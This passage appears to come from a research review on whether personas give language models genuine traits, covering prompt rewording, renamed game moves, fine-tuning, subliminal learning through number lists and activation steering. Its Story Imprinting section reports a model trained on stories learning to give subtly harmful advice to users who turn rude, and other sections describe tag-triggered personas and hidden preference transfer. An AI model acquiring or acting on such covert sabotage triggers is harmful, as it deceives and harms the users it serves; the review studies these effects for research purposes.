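A model that acts on the meaning should reach more agreements in the bottom row, even when it is described as "gullible". A model that reacts to negative language should reach fewer agreements in the right-hand column, whichever way the character is supposed to lean. Any design needs more than one paraphrase, because the results from a single paraphrase may depend on its particular words. The statistical analysis should treat the wordings as a random sample of those the researcher could have used.

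### How much any rewording changes the answers

A persona effect also has to exceed the change that any new wording would cause. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured that change with control personas. They gave seven models 162 personas, from occupations and nationalities to named politicians, each in the form "You are a …". Their 30 controls were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4.

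The models answered questions that tested knowledge, truthfulness, social bias and attitudes. In every model and dataset, answers varied more across the 162 personas than across the controls, which mostly stayed close to the results with no persona. The largest gap between two personas was 38.6 percentage points, in GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions. Persona effects are therefore more than noise from rewording, at least on these questions.

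But "helpful assistant" may be an unusually stable persona, because developers train chat models to be that. Other personas are less robust to rewording. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all their prompts by social bias, averaged over the models, with 1 as the least biased. "Black person" came 79th and "African American person" 174th. They also found that models refused to answer at very different rates for some personas with equivalent meanings, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person". Ranks can make small differences look large, and near-synonyms can have different connotations. Still, a researcher who rewords only the control will probably underestimate how much the persona's wording matters, so a personality experiment needs several versions of both the persona and the control.

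Zhou and colleagues tested whether a pattern of persona effects survives rewording. They first measured, in log-odds, the effect of each of 57 attributes, including risk tolerance, empathy, religious belief and sleep quality. They then checked whether those effects predicted the effects under a new template, which replaced "Persona" with "Profile of the respondent" and described the persona in the third person.

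They scored the predictions on 45 new questions as follows:

score = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared actual effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that no attribute has any effect scores 0. Using the old effects unchanged scored between 0.69 and 0.81 in five of six models, but only 0.28 in Qwen3. Multiplying all of Qwen3's old effects by a single number raised its score to 0.81, so rewording had mostly changed how strongly Qwen3 responded to personas, not which attributes mattered. Fitting a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question raised the scores across the six models to between 0.75 and 0.84. Most of the pattern survived the new wording, but some attributes gained or lost influence relative to others.

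In their main analysis, Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions, and calculated how much the training had multiplied the effect of each attribute. They then checked whether multipliers learned under the old wording still worked under a new one. In all six pairs of models, fitting new multipliers gave better predictions than reusing the old ones, even after an overall adjustment for strength. The advantage was small, between 0.008 and 0.039 on the same score. When the researchers changed only the sample questions and answers in the prompt, the old multipliers often remained useful.

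The old and new multipliers looked almost identical on a common measure of similarity. After a change of both wording and examples, their correlation was 0.97 to 0.99 when calculated without first subtracting the averages. Subtracting the averages lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.63. Zhou and colleagues explain the gap with an example that has only two attributes. Suppose the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9 under one wording, and 0.9 and 1.1 under another:

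similarity = (1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.98 / 2.02 = 0.98

Yet the wordings give completely different results for which attribute gained more from training. The similarity is high only because all the numbers are close to 1. In a personality study, a high correlation between the effects of a harsh prompt and those of its paraphrase could mislead in the same way. If both prompts push almost every choice in the same direction, the correlation will be high even when the trait-specific part of the effect has changed.

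These results come from small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) answering two-option questions. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. In the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, placing an attribute inside a full personal profile was more damaging than rewording, reducing the attribute's effect to between 2% and 10% of its original size.

### Questionnaires that depend on order

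The questionnaires used as manipulation checks are also sensitive to presentation. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave open models 71 personality questions in 250 random orders, leaving earlier answers in the conversation. The preprint reports that order alone shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The version published in 2026 omits this figure and reports that answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points even in models with over 400 billion parameters.

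This instability is small next to the effect of an extreme persona. Serapio-García and colleagues raised Flan-PaLM 540B's agreeableness score by 3.46 points over eight steps, or about 0.43 points per step. That is not much more than the standard deviation Tosato and colleagues found for a single question. Averaging several questions reduces the noise, unless a given order pushes them all in the same direction. Order could therefore hide the difference between "a bit" and "very" unkind, but not between unkind and kind.

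Question order affects answers only when the model can see its earlier answers, so asking each question in a separate prompt, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, eliminates the problem. The effects of paraphrasing are harder to avoid. When Tosato and colleagues used 100 rewordings of each question, answers varied more than with reordering alone in the four largest models, but not significantly more in the 19 smaller ones.

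Even consistent answers don't prove that a model has the intended trait. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles, then gave them a questionnaire in three formats. Training reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%, but it didn't make them more accurate. When asked to adopt each of the 32 combinations of high and low scores on the five traits, no model reproduced more than three correctly, where guessing would get about one, and a model without this training tied for the best result.

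### Renaming the moves

Researchers can also keep the persona the same and rename the options. If no move in a prisoner's dilemma is called "Cooperate", the word "uncooperative" in the persona matches none of the move names.

In the experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, which used no personas, neutral labels were the last of several disguises for the game. The researchers first removed the name of the game, then changed the payoffs without changing the strategic problem, and finally renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square". The cooperation rates were as follows:

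| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New payoffs as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square as well | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Only the new labels made much difference in the three larger models, while the name of the game mattered more in the smallest. That model defected when the prompt was recognizably a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated much more often when the same payoffs were presented as an ordinary task. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the bias toward the word "Cooperate" was present before instruction training, so instruction-following can't be its only cause.

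A persona experiment with named moves starts from an artificial baseline. A rate that starts at 100% can fall twice as far as one that starts at 50%, so a smaller drop after the moves are renamed may reflect the new starting point as well as the loss of a matching word. Comparing log-odds helps, as long as neither rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

New labels can introduce their own biases, since a model may prefer the first option or a particular letter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) counters this by drawing a random pair of letters for each trial, such as J and F or Q and X, and shuffling the option order every round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves Blue and Yellow and does not name the game, but it tells the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points".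 In a persona experiment, that instruction would compete with the personality, and a weak effect might only show that the model followed the instruction.

Neutral labels prevent a model from matching words in the prompt to the names of the moves, but it could still be obeying the prompt. It can read the payoffs, work out that Square is the uncooperative move and choose it because the prompt calls the model uncooperative. Models may not always manage this, since the selfish players in Han and colleagues' experiment sometimes cooperated more than the cooperative ones.

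A stricter test keeps the familiar words but swaps their consequences. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, without personas. A player who chooses "cooperate" while the other chooses "defect" goes free, and the other player serves five years, so "cooperate" is the selfish move. If a low-agreeableness persona were added, a model with a selfish disposition should choose "cooperate", while a model driven by word association should choose "defect", the generous move. An obedient model could choose either, depending on whether it takes "uncooperative" to refer to the move's name or its effect on the other player.

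Varying the persona's wording and the names of the moves in the same experiment would show how much of an effect comes from the match between them. Suppose a disagreeable persona lowers cooperation by these amounts, from similar baselines:

| | Moves called Cooperate and Defect | Moves called Circle and Square |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh adjectives | 60 points | 45 points |
| Neutral paraphrase | 30 points | 30 points |

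Renaming the moves reduces the effect of the harsh adjectives by 15 points but does not change the effect of the paraphrase, so those 15 points depend on words that the persona and the game share. Even with neutral move names, the harsh adjectives have an effect 15 points larger than the paraphrase, which could come from their harsher tone or from a stronger trait. The remaining 30 points persist when the persona is paraphrased and the moves are renamed. They could come from a disposition, or from the model understanding both descriptions and doing what they seemed to ask.

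## Can a trait be induced without naming it?

Researchers can induce a trait indirectly, without the description that even a neutral paraphrase contains. They show the model examples of a person's choices, train it on data that displays the trait, or change its internal activity while it answers.

Inducing a trait without naming it is the strongest test of the word-matching view. If a model defects only because "selfish" raises the probability of "Defect", a model made selfish without any such word should defect no more often than usual. The test is weaker against the instruction view because examples can also serve as instructions, as when a manager shows a new waiter how to fold a napkin. Training on examples has a stronger effect than showing them in a prompt, since it changes the model until the demonstrated choice becomes likely.

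### A trait called DAX-7

Ren and colleagues replaced "risk-seeking" with an invented name, DAX-7. Their prompt called DAX-7 a "user decision pattern" and listed past choices of DAX-7-high users. These users had chosen variable outcomes over stable ones, and high-variance investments over predictable ones with a similar expected value. The researchers then had the model simulate a DAX-7-high user.

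Five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters answered 18 questions about risk and 94 unrelated ones, mostly about style. The table gives the average shift in log-odds relative to a prompt with no preferences. A positive number means a shift toward the riskier option or, on the unrelated questions, toward the more striking one.

| Prompt | Risk questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk-seeking" | 15.48 | 9.06 |
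| Paraphrase without that word | 15.71 | 8.17 |
| DAX-7, defined by examples | 17.50 | 9.13 |
| DAX-7, limited to risk | 9.38 | 1.32 |
| ZIV-4, a meaningless code | 1.64 | 1.59 |

The invented name shifted the models at least as much as the real one, so the effect does not require the word "risk-seeking". The differences among the first three rows matter little on the risk questions, because a shift of 9.38 would already raise the probability of a choice from 10% to 99.9%.

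The examples, however, come close to stating the answers. If a model reads that DAX-7-high users chose variable outcomes over stable ones, it hardly needs a disposition to decide between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. It could be following the examples as an instruction, or matching the word "variable" in the examples to the same word in the question. The experiment rules out the trait's name as the cause, but not the rest of the prompt.

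Neither explanation works as well for the unrelated questions. The examples don't mention wallpaper or fonts. Only two of the 94 questions share a word with the examples, and in both cases it is a function word. The models must have connected taking risks with liking bold designs through meaning, as a stereotype does.

The version limited to risk gave no examples and never stated whether DAX-7-high users seek risk or avoid it. It described the pattern only as applying to choices involving "uncertain outcomes, variance, possible losses, or upside potential". The models still moved strongly toward the risky options. They may have inferred that someone high on a pattern about variance likes variance, or words such as "high" and "upside" may have directly made risky answers more likely. Changing "DAX-7-high" to "DAX-7-low" in the same prompt would help to separate these explanations. The models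 should become cautious if they made the inference, but should still lean toward risk if the topic words caused the shift.

Limiting the name DAX-7 to risk also cut the shift on unrelated questions from 9.13 to 1.32. But this prompt both dropped the examples and included a statement that DAX-7 had no implications for style, so it's unclear which change mattered. The statement alone may not have been enough, since Ren and colleagues found in other experiments that stating that a user is neutral on style often fails to stop such shifts.

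ZIV-4 gives a rough baseline. The prompt called it an arbitrary participant code with no behavioral meaning, and it shifted answers slightly, by about the same amount on both sets of questions. It is not a matched control, because its prompt also lacked the examples and the word "high". A closer match would define DAX-7 through past choices unrelated to risk, such as arriving early.

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, defining the invented trait with a description instead of examples. The trait shifted ratings on 17 mostly unrelated items by 0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2. The arbitrary code failed as a control here, moving answers by −0.80 when the researchers had decided in advance that a null control should stay within 0.10 of zero. Its definition included a rule to prefer options that come earlier in the list and have shorter names. The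 replication therefore shows that an invented name also shifts ratings in stronger models, but it does not measure what a meaningless code would do.

They also measured how 14 personas, including two versions of DAX-7, shifted the ratings of base models. In six pairs of models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, these shifts accounted for 62% to 81% of the variation in the shifts of the matching instruction-tuned model. Most of the pattern therefore seems to have been present before instruction tuning. This weighs against trained obedience as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out association, because a base model can still continue a text in keeping with its examples.

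### Training on choices alone

Training can induce a trait without a persona in the prompt. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a narrow set of examples. These were examples in which the choice was consistently the risky option or consistently the safe one, across a variety of scenarios, with neither option labeled as risky or safe. Afterward the models could describe what they had learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking".

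Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, reran this training on Gemma 3 12B to find out what it changed inside the model. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The adapter pushed the model's internal activity along nearly the same line whatever the text was, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

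The researchers then compared this push with the model's vocabulary. For a model trained on safe choices, the ten closest words included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for reduction in several languages. Training a single vector to add to the model's activity, instead of an adapter, worked about as well. They hypothesize that the model already had a general representation of caution, which many of its abilities draw on, and that training found it.

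That is close to the evidence needed to support the trait view, because unlabeled choices set one internal quantity that also affected something outside the training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* goes further and argues that the self-descriptions require the model to have access to its own internal states. But there is a simpler explanation that doesn't require such access. A vector that makes "cautious" more likely in general will also make it more likely when someone asks for a one-word self-description.

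Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used more varied questions on Gemma-2-9B. They asked for one-word answers and also had the model rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100. Every answer in their test matched the training, even when a single vector produced the whole effect. A push toward one word less easily explains a numerical rating, but the rating is still a statement about the model and not a choice.

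In another experiment, they trained copies of a coding model either to take financial risks or to write insecure code. The two resulting vectors were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, where 0 means no relation. Adding the financial-risk vector made the model describe its code as insecure only about 20% of the time. The financial training therefore taught the model something narrower than general recklessness. The model may still have learned a trait of financial risk-taking, since people who gamble don't necessarily write careless code.

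Training without trait labels can still have a wording effect. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B on unlabeled collections of text, such as legal, medical or literary writing, with about 69 million tokens (pieces of words) from each source. The 11 resulting models scored differently on a Big Five questionnaire. The researchers trace the differences to features of the language. For instance, they link extraversion to how often a text used imperatives. This link is tentative because there were only 11 models, but a model trained on many commands could plausibly sound more assertive on a questionnaire without having become more sociable.

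### Learning from characters in stories

Lottery training teaches the model directly what to choose. Training on stories is less like giving an order, because the choices are made by a character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on sets of 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a task. In one set, the helper's body language suggested a liking for spreadsheets and a dislike of giving emotional support, and in a second set it suggested the opposite. The helper never stated a preference and gave good advice either way, and two AI judges screened out stories whose narration made the preference explicit. The training prompts only asked for a story.

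The researchers then had the model, in its normal assistant role, choose between tasks. The second column covers tasks that never appeared in the stories.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Neutral body language | 43% | 36% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |
| No stories | 36% | 38% |

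The preference carried over to the new tasks, but much more strongly for liking than for disliking. Compared with neutral stories, stories about liking spreadsheets raised the rate of choosing logic puzzles by 25 points, while stories about disliking them lowered it by only 4.

Word association could explain part of this. The narration paired spreadsheets with pleasant or unpleasant images, such as a comparison of one helper's fingers to a pianist's, and the model may have learned to favor anything that resembles a spreadsheet. A logic puzzle is more like a spreadsheet than a romance novel is. The bystander control could test this too. If a colleague across the room, rather than the helper, reacted to the spreadsheets and the assistant's choices changed just as much, the model would have learned that spreadsheets are pleasant without taking on anyone's preference.

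Other experiments in *Story Imprinting* suggest that it does matter whose behavior the story describes. The researchers trained models on stories about two kinds of helper. When told not to do something, the polite, helpful kind began talking about bees, and the rude, dismissive kind began talking about crows. Other models learned the reverse pairing, in case one animal was easier to pick up. Given the same trigger, the assistant copied the helpful character in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one in about 10%. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the assistant dismissive, it copied the dismissive character more often than the helpful one.

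Surface patterns could explain some of this, although the researchers argue that they can't because both animals followed the same trigger equally often. A polite assistant writes polite sentences, which resemble the text around the bees, so the style of the conversation might lead the model to mention the animal that appeared with that style.

In a further test, the researchers used a placeholder for the helper's university and filled it in only after writing the stories, so that helpers from elite and ordinary universities were otherwise alike. GPT-4.1 copied the elite-university helper's habit in 49.6% of conversations and the ordinary-university helper's in 21.7%. The assistant doesn't normally mention having attended either kind of university, so it seems unlikely that GPT-4.1 was matching its own style to that of the stories. The model appears to have linked each habit to a kind of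 person and copied the habit more often when the assistant resembled that kind.

The stories also produced behavior that no prompt asked for. In a set of 6,000, only 100 showed a helper who started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on the full set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories only. It never gave harmful advice to polite users. Instruction-following is a poor explanation, because the users wanted good advice and the model had earlier been trained to give it. But sabotaging rude people is a specific habit, and the experiment doesn't establish that the model became more vindictive in general.

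### Preferences hidden in numbers

Training data can pass on a preference without depicting any behavior, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats more often than it did before training. The student never sees a persona, so lexical leakage from one is impossible.

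The preference depended heavily on the training setup. In a test with wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterward. The effect peaked with an adapter of a particular size, shrank with much smaller or larger ones, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

The preference also depended on the system prompt. Training had used Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". With an empty prompt at test time, the student that had reached 50.4% mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. For cats and eagles, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The researchers had induced a preference without naming it, but it came to depend on an unrelated word, so it would fail the rewording test for a trait effect.

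Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, did find transfer when they trained all of the students' weights, but it was tiny. The odds of preferring a raven to a snail were about 2% to 4% higher in students of a raven-loving teacher than in students of a snail-loving one. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in the sampled answers that Nief and colleagues counted.

Kim and Choi also tested whether the traces in the data depend on how the teacher's persona is worded. They gave teachers 16 traits (eight emotions and a love for each of eight rare animals) and asked for lists in formats without words, such as numbers or punctuation. They then banned each format's usual characters. The traits showed up in the remaining characters, sometimes as the trait's name and sometimes as unusual combinations of symbols.

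Describing a trait in different words reproduced much of its symbol pattern in Qwen3-4B. The most agreement one could expect is that between two samples from the same wording, and agreement between the two wordings was 44% to 93% of that. Patterns for different traits did not resemble each other. The patterns therefore depend largely on the trait, although at the low end changing the wording removed more than half of the possible agreement.

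The traces may carry the idea of an animal more than a fondness for it. Teachers given a love of an animal and teachers made to think often about it left similar patterns, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.78. The animal's meaning also affected the numbers. Teachers given a love of lions or elephants wrote more numbers of 700 and above, and those given a love of mice or snails wrote more below 300. GPT-4o made a similar association by meaning when the word "yellow" led it to "school bus driver."

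Fine-tuning had an even narrower effect. Kim and Choi trained some teachers on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the raven", which mainly made them more likely to write the first fragment of the animal's name. When the name "chub" was banned, a teacher trained to love that fish wrote words such as "chum". Training a model to like, dislike or merely mention an animal raised the probability of the animal's name by similar amounts, both in questions about liking and in questions about disliking. Teachers given the preference in a prompt did distinguish liking from disliking.

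The training answers named the animal every time, so this was not indirect induction. But the result suggests that fine-tuning is an imperfect control for wording, because training can itself create a word-level bias. The risk experiments avoid the most obvious form of this problem by leaving the options unlabeled.

### Steering the model's activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can add a trait while it works, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Persona vectors are directions in these activations. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes them in four steps:

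1. Write five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Keep only answers that another model scores at 50 or more out of 100, both for expressing the intended trait and for coherence.
4. Average the activations over the words of the answers in each set, and subtract one average from the other.

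Written as a formula, with h for the activations at one layer:

persona vector = average h (answers with the trait) − average h (answers with the opposite)

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations:

steered h = original h + α × persona vector

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model toward the opposite trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a version of this method for 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used one for 240.

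Steering can carry wording effects even though the test prompt contains no persona, because the subtraction removes only what the two sets of answers have in common. If the first set came from an instruction to be "selfish", those answers will probably contain more words like "mine" and "deserve" and have a harsher tone, and the vector will include these differences along with any disposition. Using many questions averages out the topics, but not a word that appears in every instruction for the trait.

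One solution is to derive the direction from the model's choices, as *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) did using gambles that state only probabilities and prizes. The paper measured the model's attitude to risk in two ways and computed a direction from each. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between the two directions was −0.63 in the first layer and 0.64 in layer 41. Removing trait words from the procedure evidently doesn't guarantee a single, well-defined direction for risk.

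Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of finding a risk direction, from four kinds of source. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they played two games. In one, players flip cards, and in the other they pump up a balloon. Players earn more the further they go, but risk a loss. They also gave the steered models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on willingness to take risks.

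Adding any vector can disturb a model, so the researchers compared each effect with those of random vectors. The table gives median effects in standard deviations of the random ones, where an effect had to exceed about 3.5 to count:

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for the game, such as flipping many cards | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
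| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from trait descriptions changed the models' self-descriptions but not their choices. The last two rows cover 40 combinations of method, model and game, and the effect on choices did not pass the threshold in any of them. Making the vectors up to eight times as strong did not change this result. On the questionnaires, the effect passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations. One of the methods was the persona-vector recipe itself.

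Orders for the game appeared to change both, but much of their effect on choices came from wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the vectors associated with twelve shortcuts, such as references to large quantities, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. One of the original orders told the model to flip as many cards as possible. Those words were not in the test prompt, but the vector still made the model prefer large numbers in the game.

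Directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect in the same test, so they depended much less on such cues. But only 7% of their effect carried over from the game they came from to the other one. A direction that makes a model flip more cards without making it pump the balloon more reflects a habit specific to one game rather than a general appetite for risk.

So none of the four sources produced a trait effect as defined here. This is serious evidence against the trait view for small models, especially since Kocielnik and colleagues report a similar ordering of methods with prompts instead of steering. But it covers only one trait and two games, and steering toward agreeableness did make models easier to exploit, as the section on the trait view mentioned.

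The results also seem to conflict with those of Betley and colleagues, whose models learned only from choices yet described themselves as risk-seeking. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. A direction computed from one card game can work just by favoring more flips, whereas a model trained to pick the risky option in many different scenarios has to learn something the scenarios share. If so, a direction computed from choices in many different games should transfer better and also affect the questionnaires.

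Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changed choices with one that changed questionnaire answers, and then reversed the questionnaire direction. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A persona can therefore pass a questionnaire-based manipulation check even though the model's choices went the other way.

### One character, several methods

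Comparing induction methods on the same model shows how much the method matters. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used four methods to induce characters such as Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in GPT-4.1: biographical examples in the prompt, a two-sentence system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning meant to make the character appear only when the prompt contains special tags. They scored how firmly the model kept up the identity and how far its behavior shifted toward harm.

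All four versions gave their name as Voldemort or Tom Riddle, the character's original name. But when asked how a leader can silence critical journalists, the version induced with examples refused to answer. The tag-triggered version suggested restrictive media laws, the ordinary fine-tuned one suggested finding compromising material, and the version with a system prompt gave its advice in the character's voice. Across the whole test, examples changed the model's values least. The system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, but fine-tuning produced more harmful behavior on some measures.

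The most indirect of the methods that left the weights unchanged altered the model's stated identity but had little effect on what it would do. This is evidence against the idea that a model that adopts an identity automatically adopts the matching disposition. But the harmful questions set the persona against the model's safety training, which may have hidden a weaker disposition. Such a disposition would be easier to detect in harmless choices, such as whether Voldemort would share a prize.

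Depth of identity also depended on the model. With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 out of 1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96. Claude rarely refused the questions about identity, but it mostly kept answering as an assistant. A failed induction like this is easy to mistake for a trait that has no effect on choices.

Question wording affected even this comparison. One test of the tag-triggered version asked the model to step out of character and describe its relationship to the default assistant. When the question was leading, 80% of answers suggested that the persona regarded the assistant as its subordinate, compared with none when the question was open. Berczi and colleagues switched to open questions for their main results, but most of those results rest on only eight samples per question.

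## Does the trait reach tasks the prompt does not mention?

A model that calls itself Voldemort may still answer like a polite assistant, so researchers also need to test it on tasks the prompt does not mention.

### What makes a task held-out

A held-out task must avoid the persona's vocabulary and stated behaviors, and researchers must decide before they see the results which way the trait should move choices. The table applies the first two conditions to three tests of the persona "You are a character who is agreeable, cooperative, empathetic."

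| Test | Shares words with the persona? | Involves a stated behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself on "Likes to cooperate" | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing "Cooperate" or "Defect" in a game | Yes | Yes |
| Reconsidering a moral dilemma after a user disagrees | No | No, though "agreeable" comes close |

The third condition matters because almost any result can look like an effect of the trait afterward. An agreeable character might give in to the user to keep the peace, or might hold firm out of compassion for the people in the dilemma. If the researchers haven't chosen between these predictions in advance, either result will seem to show that the persona worked.

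### Self-descriptions moved more than behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave this agreeable persona and several variants to 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second set of personas described self-regulation, with words such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". The researchers wrote each persona in three formats and compared it with default prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant".

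The researchers tested each trait with a questionnaire and a behavioral task. For agreeableness, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched. They expected more switching at higher agreeableness because agreeable people tend to conform. For self-regulation, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card lost points and ended the game. Self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks, so the researchers expected the model to turn over fewer cards at higher self-regulation.

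They then tested how well each score predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. The table gives the range of the coefficient β across the three formats. β is the change in the log-odds that the persona was present when the score rises by one standard deviation.

| Persona | Questionnaire score | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 |

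A β of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, while a β of 0.03 multiplies them by 1.03. This contrast exaggerates the difference in effect size, because β can become very large when a score separates two conditions almost perfectly. A small β, however, is roughly the difference between the conditions in standard deviations. In people, if a trait correlates with a behavior at 0.20, someone two standard deviations above average on the trait would be about 0.4 standard deviations above average on the behavior. The agreeable persona's effect was smaller than that in every format, although it came fairly close in one.

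Averaging over models may also have hidden some effects. In runs without trait personas, higher self-reported agreeableness was associated with less switching in small models and more switching in large ones. Both associations were statistically significant, but they nearly canceled out in the combined data. Reporting the persona effect separately for each model would show whether opposing persona effects canceled out too.

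The prediction for the card game is also questionable, because the prompt told the model to maximize its points. Suppose 31 cards earn 10 points each and one card loses 100. Turning over an nth card improves the expected score as long as

10 × (32 − n) > 100

so the best plan is to turn over 21 or 22 cards. If the bad card loses 250 points, the best plan is 6 or 7. A disciplined, goal-oriented player should therefore turn over more cards than a timid one in the first game. The lack of an effect on risk-taking is weaker evidence against a trait than the lack of an effect on switching.

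Another possible explanation for the gap is that questionnaires written for humans measure the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The models' answers formed five reliable scales, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was only 0.09. For caution, the quality people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero.

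These differences are between models without personas, so they don't show that personas fail to change behavior, but they are another reason not to rely on questionnaires as manipulation checks. Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. An AI judge could therefore find that a trait had reached a new task when human readers would see little change.

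### Answers that stay in view

*The Personality Illusion* collected questionnaire answers and choices in separate conversations. A June 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues), tested whether this separation, or the breadth of the Big Five, explained the gap between answers and choices. It covered 11 models and four tasks: the card game, the moral dilemmas, a test of confidence in factual answers, and an implicit bias test in which the model matched words to social groups.

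Some questionnaires measured the Big Five. Others, based on the theory of planned behavior, had items about the task itself, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The table shows how well these task-specific self-reports predicted behavior.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
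| Switching after disagreement | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Turning over cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The specific questionnaire did well when the task followed in the same conversation, judged against the correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behavior in people. Under the same conditions, the highest correlation for any Big Five trait on the first three tasks was only 0.07. Asking about a specific behavior improves prediction, but the questionnaire then provides no evidence of a general trait, because it names the task it is supposed to predict.

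The collapse for switching reveals a shared-context confound. When the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, the model can still see its answers and may act consistently with them. The questions can also act as suggestions. Each questionnaire had one version about deferring to others when uncertain and another about independent judgment, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. Either process would link self-reports to behavior without any lasting disposition.

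Researchers could separate the two processes by editing the conversation. If they replaced the model's answers with the opposite ones and its behavior changed to match, the model would be staying consistent with the answers in the conversation. If its behavior instead depended on which version of the questionnaire it had seen, the questions themselves would be influencing it.

Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 varied character descriptions to test whether personas could restore the link by giving the model a stable identity in both conversations. Self-reports became more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but no model that had lost the link regained it. The link was weaker with personas in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models where it was clearly positive across separate conversations.

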